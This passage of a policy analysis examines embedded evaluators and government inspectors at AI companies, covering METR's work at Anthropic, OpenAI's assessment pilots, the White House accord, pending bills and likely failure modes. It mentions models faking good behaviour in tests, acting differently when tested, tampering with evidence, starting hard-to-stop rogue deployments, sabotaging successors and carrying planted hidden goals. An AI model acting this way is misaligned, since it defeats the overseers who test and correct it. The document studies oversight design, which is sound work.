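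Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy on new models, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. In its October announcement, Anthropic had also justified secrecy on the grounds that some safety information could help malicious actors. It presented evaluators as a way around the problem, since they can see the confidential material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

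The commercial reason is plausible. A good account of what is speeding up Anthropic's research would be valuable to its competitors, and Amodei already thinks the industry is moving too fast. But the same reason could be used to withhold evidence that was merely embarrassing. Outsiders have to take METR's word about what is missing, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

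The terms for this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The defined categories it announced in October are narrower, so future reports may have less redacted. The difference may not be large, though, because Anthropic's examples of commercially sensitive information include details about computing power and training.

Anthropic also hopes eventually to have several evaluators with full access, each publishing its own analysis. Readers could then at least compare the evaluators' judgements of evidence that readers cannot see themselves.

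Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this. Evaluators will need figures like this split to verify that a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

In September, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity (Cotra 2026). Cotra argued that the science of controlling advanced AI is too young for evaluators to only verify companies' claims, most of which are too vague to test. Evaluators should also produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The August report on OpenAI comes fairly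 close to this standard, but the November report on Anthropic falls well short.

### The dispute over METR's independence

The sharpest criticism of the arrangement appeared in September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was not a meaningful check because it was too close to the company, had too few people, and could stay only as long as Anthropic wanted.

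METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and sensibly suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. In November, METR disclosed that a member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, a check that was missing for the MMS inspector who negotiated a job with an oil company while inspecting its platforms.

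The argument about money is weaker. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges has no proof that the money was meant for METR all along, but thinks it probably was. METR discloses that AI companies give it access and free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. But it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so the $400,000 of credits it used at OpenAI was small by comparison. METR could probably afford to buy tokens, but it needs a company's permission to work in its offices.

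METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six evaluators is fewer than the smallest team the New York Fed had at a large financial firm in 2014, and the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan. A larger team could still miss serious problems, as the OCC's examiners missed the London Whale trades, but six people will have to leave most of Anthropic's work unexamined.

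Gyges also objects to the comparison with bank regulators because they work for the government and can have people sent to prison. The point about prison overstates what examiners usually achieve, since no court convicted anyone of misleading the examiners at JPMorgan. The more important difference is that a bank cannot opt out of supervision. The October terms gave METR a clearer right to publish, but Anthropic can apparently still end METR's access.

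METR's published criticism of Anthropic in October and November is good evidence that personal ties have not silenced it, but weaker evidence that it says everything it would say if its access were secure. The footnote in the August report shows that wanting to keep companies cooperative can influence how METR words its findings, and in November METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

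## Proposals to place government inspectors inside AI companies

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI were there because the companies had invited them. As of December 2026, no federal law puts inspectors inside American AI companies. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire external auditors. Members of Congress have proposed three major bills, one of which would place government evaluators inside the companies.

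### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks in the two-page accord. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and a separate internal team should make sure the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

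The auditor reports to the board of the company that hired it. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though the signatories agreed that turning it into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan 2026). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may start before the standards exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves.

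The accord also does not set qualifications for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argues that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers' firms sell audits and could gain from rules that exclude cheaper rivals, but Gujarat's cheap and often false audits support their argument.

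Londono (2026) is more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and welcomes the accord as a step toward self-regulation. The accord's main advantage is speed, because if the companies meet their deadline, they will have auditors about three months after signing, much sooner than under any of the bills.

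The companies also have reasons outside the accord to comply. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight in June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one. The order he signed called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

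The government can therefore already stop a model, but outsiders cannot check the government's reasons. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the confidential White House AI framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

### What the bills would do

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the much longer draft it came from. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version.

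Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed in the autumn, as did the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican. Its sponsors had released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

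| Plan | Who checks | When a model can be stopped | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor hired by the company | Only if the company decides to stop it | Signed, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | If the government finds it dangerous | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release, which needs government approval | Bill |
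| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Before release, if it seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's outline | Embedded evaluators, plus outside testers | During training or before release | Proposal from a company's chief executive |

An independent verification organisation is a private body that checks companies on the government's behalf. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world results, according to Capitol Releases. Competition could attract talent and improve methods. But if companies choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers may also compete for clients by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors evidently did.

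Government evaluators would not depend on the companies they evaluate for their next contract. That matters more than whether taxpayers fund them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, pays its examiners largely out of fees it charges banks, but a bank cannot replace an examiner it dislikes.

The bills also differ in which models they would cover. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. A company may use its best model for months to write code and run experiments before selling it, and a check only at release would miss that period. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants can similarly observe periods that visiting inspectors miss.

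When Anthropic announced its work with Accenture in September, it acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). A law could settle the question of access by listing the records a company must hand over. Otherwise, evaluators and companies will have to negotiate each request, as METR did for its datasets at OpenAI.

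None of the three bills gives the evaluator the final say on a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act leaves that decision to the Commerce Secretary, who would judge models against safety standards set by the government. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so an official who wanted to block a model would have less basis for defending the decision if the company objected. NRC staff had similar trouble defending their deadline at Davis-Besse.

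A company that refused entry to an auditor under the accord would break a promise but not the law. A licensing system like MONITOR's gives companies a much stronger reason to admit auditors, because a company that will not let anyone examine its model cannot expect approval to release it. The SAFE AI Act would add further pressure by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued of an earlier blueprint that liability is what would create consequences for breaching a company's other obligations.

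Besides testing individual models, the federal testing centre in the SAFE AI Act could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities, or the resources they put into development, within set limits. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Enforcing such a limit would require access to a company's internal records, and METR's work at Anthropic showed that the speed of research is hard to measure even with that access.

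The biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. If Trump signed the bill in early 2027, its evaluators would probably not arrive until the second half of 2028. Until then, the Secretary would lack most of the evidence needed to use the emergency orders well.

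None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they would need Trump's signature, and he has resisted new AI safety rules.

### Amodei's outline and the states

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and wider control over the pace of development. Amodei suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause, which he considers neither possible nor desirable.

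This is closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the draft bill Anthropic had shown to lawmakers, which Politico published a month earlier, in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. Amodei may have changed his mind after the criticism, or the essay may describe what he would like and the draft what his company thought it could get. Either way, lawmakers should judge Anthropic's position by the legislative text it supports.

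David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November outline as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Like Stigler, he seems to have meant rules that keep competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new company cannot. But the rules would also slow Anthropic down, and a company can gain from a rule without having captured anyone. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage by applying the rules only to the few companies that train the most powerful models.

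Some states have moved faster than Congress. Amodei cites California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law relies mostly on disclosure and does not put inspectors in developers' offices. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, noted shortly before the November elections that California had just joined a few other states in adopting a form of independent verification.

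Congress could still override such laws. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. In September, consumer groups and AI safety organisations sent the Senate a letter demanding that those laws be left in place, that audits be mandatory, and that the government set the standards instead of the companies (ARI (2026)).

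### Officials or private evaluators?

Leicht makes the fullest case for private evaluators. He wants a few people from an outside organisation at each leading company all the time, reading its internal messages, looking through logs and asking to speak to executives. They would investigate incidents, assess the company's safety practices and call the government if they saw something alarming. He thinks they should watch the whole company because a dangerous decision about how to train a model may come long before there is a finished model to test.

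Leicht's first argument is that the government lacks the talent for this work, whereas evaluators such as METR already do it and can hire quickly. They also have a working relationship with the companies' safety teams. He predicts that everyone would stop talking if intelligence officials joined a team's discussion channel. He is right that legal authority does not make people talk. Miners at Upper Big Branch were too afraid of losing their jobs to use an anonymous government hotline. But employees at nuclear plants do bring safety complaints to resident inspectors, who are government officials.

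Several departments are competing to run AI policy, and Leicht also worries that a team of government experts built in one of them may be useless if another wins. A private organisation could work for whichever department wins. He also thinks permanent access to a company is too intrusive for officials to have, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's presence inside Chinese firms. The comparison seems exaggerated for a country that has had examiners inside its largest banks since the 1980s. Still, an official who can read all of a company's messages could misuse that access in ways that a nuclear inspector could not.

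One argument for using government officials as inspectors is their legal power. Congress can give them a right of entry that a company cannot withdraw, and people who lie to a federal investigator can go to prison, as the security chief at Upper Big Branch did. Using officials also avoids the need to build a network of private assessors from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that with only about five leading AI developers, government-run assessment might be both faster and more independent than such a network.

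Five companies would need a manageable 40 to 105 inspectors if the government used teams the size of the New York Fed's in 2014, which had between eight and 21 people per firm. Private evaluators would also have to grow a great deal, since METR has only about 35 employees. Leicht admits this and calls the field "not quite an ecosystem yet". The harder problem for the government would be recruiting people who understand AI, because the companies can pay them far more. Without that expertise, inspectors might have to rely on the companies to explain what they see, as some MMS inspectors did.

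Either kind of inspector could be captured. Leicht concedes that evaluators who get on well with a company may be reluctant to criticise it, but he expects this to matter less once the government requires companies to let them in. A legal requirement would ease METR's worry that companies might not invite it back after harsh findings. It would help less with inspectors who befriend or defer to the company's staff. The New York Fed's examiners had a legal right to be inside Goldman Sachs, and one still worried about questioning the bank too hard.

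Leicht suggests rotating evaluators and having more organisations do the work. He accepts that the government would also have to oversee the evaluators, which requires some of the expertise he says it lacks. This weakens his first argument, though he is probably right that checking an evaluator's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it.

Who chooses and pays the evaluators may matter more than whether they are officials. In the study of factory audits, payment by the supplier or its agent made about twice as much difference as familiarity. A government could hire private evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Officials would keep the power to demand access and to act on what the evaluators found. One of Leicht's suggestions, turning some evaluators into federally funded research centres, is similar.

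### Direction from the White House

The SAFE AI Act would give much of its power to a testing centre in the Commerce Department. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though many people still use its older initials, CAISI. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). The report raised concerns about the centre's independence.

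The request is not evidence that anyone changed a test result. The White House may have to respond to a dangerous model within hours, so it has a good reason to want information quickly. But an informal channel may leave no record of what staff passed on or what they heard back, much like the NRC's meeting about Davis-Besse, for which no minutes were kept.

This pressure would come from elected politicians and their staff instead of the industry, so it would not be capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Presidents, unlike companies, have a legitimate claim to direct policy. The danger is that they will also influence the findings. A captured agency tends to be too lenient, whereas a politically directed one might be lenient to a company the president likes and harsh to its competitor. Without published standards, outsiders would struggle to tell a political decision from a technical one.

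The two problems can also combine. A company that cannot win over the inspectors may lobby the White House, which could then tell the testing centre to be lenient with it. That would meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture if the lobbying caused the change, even though every inspector had stayed honest.

Private evaluators are only partly protected from this. Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time, so in his short-term plan the White House would call a company and tell it to let the evaluators in. He expects companies to agree because they would not want to risk the consequences of refusing. He calls this arrangement "objectionable" but thinks it is the best available. The evaluators would not take daily orders from officials, but the White House would still decide which incidents they investigated and whether anyone acted on the results.

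Rotation and cooling-off periods target ties to the company and do little against political pressure. It would help more to require the testing centre to publish its standards, record any instructions from the White House and send its findings to Congress and the president at the same time. Some findings would have to stay secret, such as a method for getting a model to help make a weapon. But members of Congress with security clearances could read them, and would know if the Commerce Secretary had released a model against the centre's advice.

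## How inspectors inside AI companies are likely to fail

The failures at banks, mines and power plants suggest six ways inspection inside AI companies could go wrong. The evidence from AI companies so far comes from voluntary arrangements, most of them only months old, so each prediction below includes a sign that would help confirm or refute it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that people from four organisations would assess its models from inside the company: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its six-week pilot offers nothing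 comparable to employee-like access.

### Companies will choose what inspectors see

JPMorgan left key results out of its reports to the OCC, and the examiners took two months to notice. An AI company could limit what evaluators see without deceiving anyone. It keeps its best models and research in compartments that only certain employees may enter, because competitors and foreign spies want them. This is lawful and sensible, but evaluators outside a compartment have to rely on the company to tell them what is inside.

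*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, calls one form of this problem "portfolio blindness". A company runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. An evaluator may correctly find that the public model is well controlled while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company.

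The early evidence supports the prediction. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if Apollo's team hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must bring in the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

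Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). This keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true account by declining to confirm it, though Apollo may say when that has happened. Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026). OpenAI replied to such criticism that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

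The agreements make the prediction testable. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits on Apollo's work. If later incidents keep turning up in systems that evaluators asked to see and could not, companies are selecting evidence in a way that matters, whatever their motives, but if most incidents come from places where evaluators had already looked, the refusals did little harm.

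### Inspectors will see warnings they cannot interpret

The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse knew about the rust but did not understand what it meant. Evaluators at AI companies are less likely to have that problem, because they are specialists. Anthropic expects them to understand, for example, how a model can fake good behaviour during a test. The larger problem is that specialists do not agree on what counts as dangerous. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment".

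METR and Anthropic could not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, even though both groups were capable and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic thought its private estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was more likely too high than too low, as Brinsa reports. METR saw the same private report and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure of them.

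One test of this prediction is to have two teams rate the same evidence independently. If their ratings often differ, the teams lack a common standard. Another test is to search evaluators' files after an incident. If the evaluators had already read transcripts containing the warning, they had the access they needed but did not recognise the danger.

### Governments will soften findings about companies they need

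MMS inspected the same oil companies that paid the government billions of dollars in royalties. A government that wants its country to lead in AI has a similar conflict of interest, especially if it also buys the models. If an inspector reports that a model is unsafe, a superior might weigh the report against a military programme that already uses the model.

The American government is a large customer of AI companies. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, note that it signed agreements in August 2025 to supply its agencies with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Pentagon also signed agreements with four AI companies that year, each worth up to $200 million. The three writers worry most that officials could get a company to make a model secretly loyal to them, since the only agencies able to check for this are also in the executive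 branch. Officials could soften an ordinary safety finding much more easily, because an inspector's superior would only have to edit a paragraph.

The conflict could also make the government too harsh. The government can cancel contracts, refuse export licences for chips or bring antitrust cases, and in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. This prediction is the least tested of the six, because no government inspectors work inside American AI companies yet and the government's evaluations are classified.

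Comparing inspectors' drafts with the final versions would test this prediction. The prediction is right if superiors weaken findings without a technical reason, and do so more often when a department depends on the model. A published finding against a model in wide government use would be evidence against the prediction. Outsiders can make the comparison only if a law requires the agency to keep its drafts and show them to Congress or an inspector general.

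### A small field will discourage criticism

At MMS's Lake Charles office, inspectors and oil company staff belonged to the same social circles. People who can test advanced AI are also a small group, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that they increasingly work for private companies, which pay better than the government. An evaluator may hope to work for the company they are evaluating, or have friends who already do.

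Inspectors can stand to gain much more than a salary from staying on good terms with an AI company. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but few bank examiners have had so much to gain from a good relationship with a bank.

The clearest evidence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to see whether AI agents could set up a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR disclosed that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the exercise:

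- A company could withdraw without METR telling anyone.
- METR objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a good deal.
- It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Leaving out a claim one cannot defend is ordinary good practice. Letting companies withdraw silently is more worrying, because readers would not have known if a fifth company had taken part and dropped out to avoid a bad result. Avoiding comparisons also gives up a good way to spot weaknesses.

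There is also good evidence against capture. The four companies had no right to approve the report. In May METR wrote that Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small and poorly framed survey. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic would be very unlikely to publish that criticism.

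Researchers could test this prediction by having a team with no ties to a company judge the same evidence as the embedded team. If the embedded team is consistently milder, its ties to the company probably affect its judgment. Familiarity made little difference in the factory audits, so a large gap between the two teams would be surprising. Researchers could also check whether evaluators who later took jobs at a company had written milder findings about it.

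### Findings will come too late

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed while its examiners were still preparing an enforcement agreement, and AI companies change faster than banks. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July, 113 days earlier, might have crossed a warning threshold. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them.

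Outsiders have also usually tested a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model in internal use might try to sabotage its successor long before any customer saw either. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body that would review models for up to 30 days before release, which would usually be too late to catch problems that arise this early.

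METR's next assessment at OpenAI should help, because it could reveal problems that a test of the finished model would miss. METR is due to examine saved versions of the model and monitoring records from the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

Even an early finding achieves little if nobody can act on it. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than sending them only to the staff whose work it assesses. But Transluce's summary of the terms mentions no deadline for a reply. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will not know whether the committee has received findings about those models that call for a response.

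The best test of this prediction would be for the evaluator to publish when the company received each serious finding and when it made the decision that finding concerned. The prediction is right if most findings arrive after the decision, or arrive in time and change nothing. Even one well-documented case of a company postponing a training run because of an evaluator's finding would be strong evidence that evaluators can affect decisions.

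### The public will trust the inspection too much

Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his firm. An AI company could likewise truthfully tell customers, courts and legislators that independent evaluators work in its offices, and many would assume that the evaluators approve of what they see. Legislators might then see less need for a law, and the company less need for its own safety staff.

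The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI presented its programme as giving people "a clearer view" of how companies manage risks, although the assessors had only just signed their agreements. By October it had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators depend on employees who know where to look, and would find it hard to make up for losing them, but the firings are not evidence that OpenAI was replacing its safety staff with evaluators.

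Evaluators have not encouraged complacency. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic made people in the field more worried about how close companies are to automating AI research. Transluce warns that assessments like its own cannot replace other forms of public oversight. The danger of complacency will probably grow once reports become routine and mostly mild, because fewer people will read past the conclusion.

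Other checks on an AI company are getting weaker if the company cites its evaluators as a reason to oppose a new law or dismiss a lawsuit, or if it publishes less about its own safety work once the evaluators arrive. Those checks are getting stronger if legislators use the evaluators' findings to write stricter rules.

### Where the analogy breaks

Good logs give evaluators at an AI company a large advantage over a mine inspector, who cannot go back and measure yesterday's air. Evaluators can search months of logs at once and compare one set with another, as METR did at OpenAI with a random sample of messages. A company that wanted to hide something would have to alter every record that mentioned it. But the company decides which logs to keep, and some of the agents METR investigated had tampered with the evidence.

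Evaluators can also publish, and say when a company has removed something, whereas the Federal Reserve's letters to Goldman Sachs remain secret.

AI companies are also harder to inspect because their models change quickly. A resident inspector can spend a year or two learning a nuclear plant, but an AI company may replace its best model several times in that period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further.

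AI also has few accepted safety limits like the one-gallon limit on leaks at Davis-Besse. That limit was falsely reassuring, but exceeding it would at least have been a clear violation. Unlike a reactor, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

AI companies also have stronger reasons for secrecy. Nguyen and colleagues point out that tests of advanced AI will soon produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no examination by the brokerage industry's self-regulator has ever done. An organisation with access to every leading AI company would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

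### Access without a copy of the model

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards, so companies guard them closely. But inspectors can judge most safety decisions without access to the weights. An inspector needs decision logs, release checklists, incident reports and staff interviews to find out who approved a model for internal use, what test results they had seen and whether anyone objected.

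Some questions do require the weights. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and the training data, and a team that could only question the model failed. But inspectors can use the weights without having a copy. The company can keep them on its own machines, let inspectors submit tests, and send back only the results. Brundage and colleagues add that the company should not be able to watch these tests, or it could train its models to pass them. OpenMined, which develops software for this purpose, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though so far only on small models that are not in real use.

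Simpler precautions also help. Inspectors can work on site, on monitored, company-issued laptops. A cap on how much data can leave those laptops would block the weights of an advanced model, which fill enormous files, but still let through a decision log, which is small.

A cap would not protect a training method that an inspector can remember and describe in a paragraph. Companies have to protect secrets like that with contracts, penalties and limits on who knows them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

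Even a law that listed the records a company must show would probably have to allow some exclusions for security. The company could log each exclusion with a reason. A reviewer with a security clearance, who worked for neither the company nor an agency that buys its models, could then check the reason against the excluded material. If a company refused access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

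A log of exclusions covers only systems the company admits to having. Auditors can look for others by tracking computing power. Suppose a company's chips could do 100 units of work in a month and the company accounts for 85. The chips may have been idle the rest of the time, or they may have trained a model that nobody mentioned, and the auditor can ask the company to prove which. A similar check would probably have exposed Madoff's fraud. But this accounting is technically difficult, and for now evaluators have to trust much of what companies tell them about computing power.

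### Funding, second teams and deadlines

Evaluators disagree about payment. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. A pooled fund, like the one in Gujarat, could satisfy both if AI companies paid into it by a fixed formula and had no say in who was hired.

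Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar industry money from influencing the standards that define a safe model, though companies could pay for shared testing tools. They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

The people who propose these systems may stand to gain from them. Fathom sponsored a California bill to create a system of private verifiers and hoped to become one, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include people from Fathom, METR, Apollo and Transluce. Legislators should listen to them for their expertise, but also consult people who will not be bidding for the work.

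A second inspection team would help with both misread warnings and reluctance to criticise. It should see the first team's raw evidence but not its conclusions. The field is so small that the two teams may share friends and assumptions, so the second could include people from other professions, such as accident investigators. These outsiders might not be able to interpret a model's reasoning, but they could tell whether managers had dealt with a warning properly.

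Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team to test the models that officials use, as a guard against softening by the government. The team's staff would not answer to the president, although companies could still lobby the members of Congress who controlled its budget. Because Congress moves slowly, they suggest that independent researchers start testing publicly available models now, since officials also use many of these.

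A company should have to answer a serious finding before it takes the next step, such as starting a larger training run or giving more employees access to the model, and a named executive should sign the answer. A rule that gave the company 30 days to answer might let it use the model internally for the whole month. Brundage and colleagues propose reviews triggered by events like these, along with yearly checks of things that change slowly, such as how managers make decisions.

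They also want findings to lapse once the conditions behind them no longer hold, which would make it harder for a company to keep citing an old report. To tell readers how much a report can support, they grade audits on four levels:

| Level | Typical work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks testing one system | Largely takes the company's statements on trust |
| 2. Moderate | Months of tests, documents and interviews | Assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
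| 3. High | Several years, with authority to examine anything | Could miss very sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections | Could miss completely new methods of evasion |

They very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily.

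On this scale, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are close to level 1, and Apollo's four months are closer to level 2. METR's team at Anthropic has broader access than either, but falls short of level 3 as long as the company can withhold whole categories of information. None of the three could rule out deliberate deception, and they should state this at the start of their reports.
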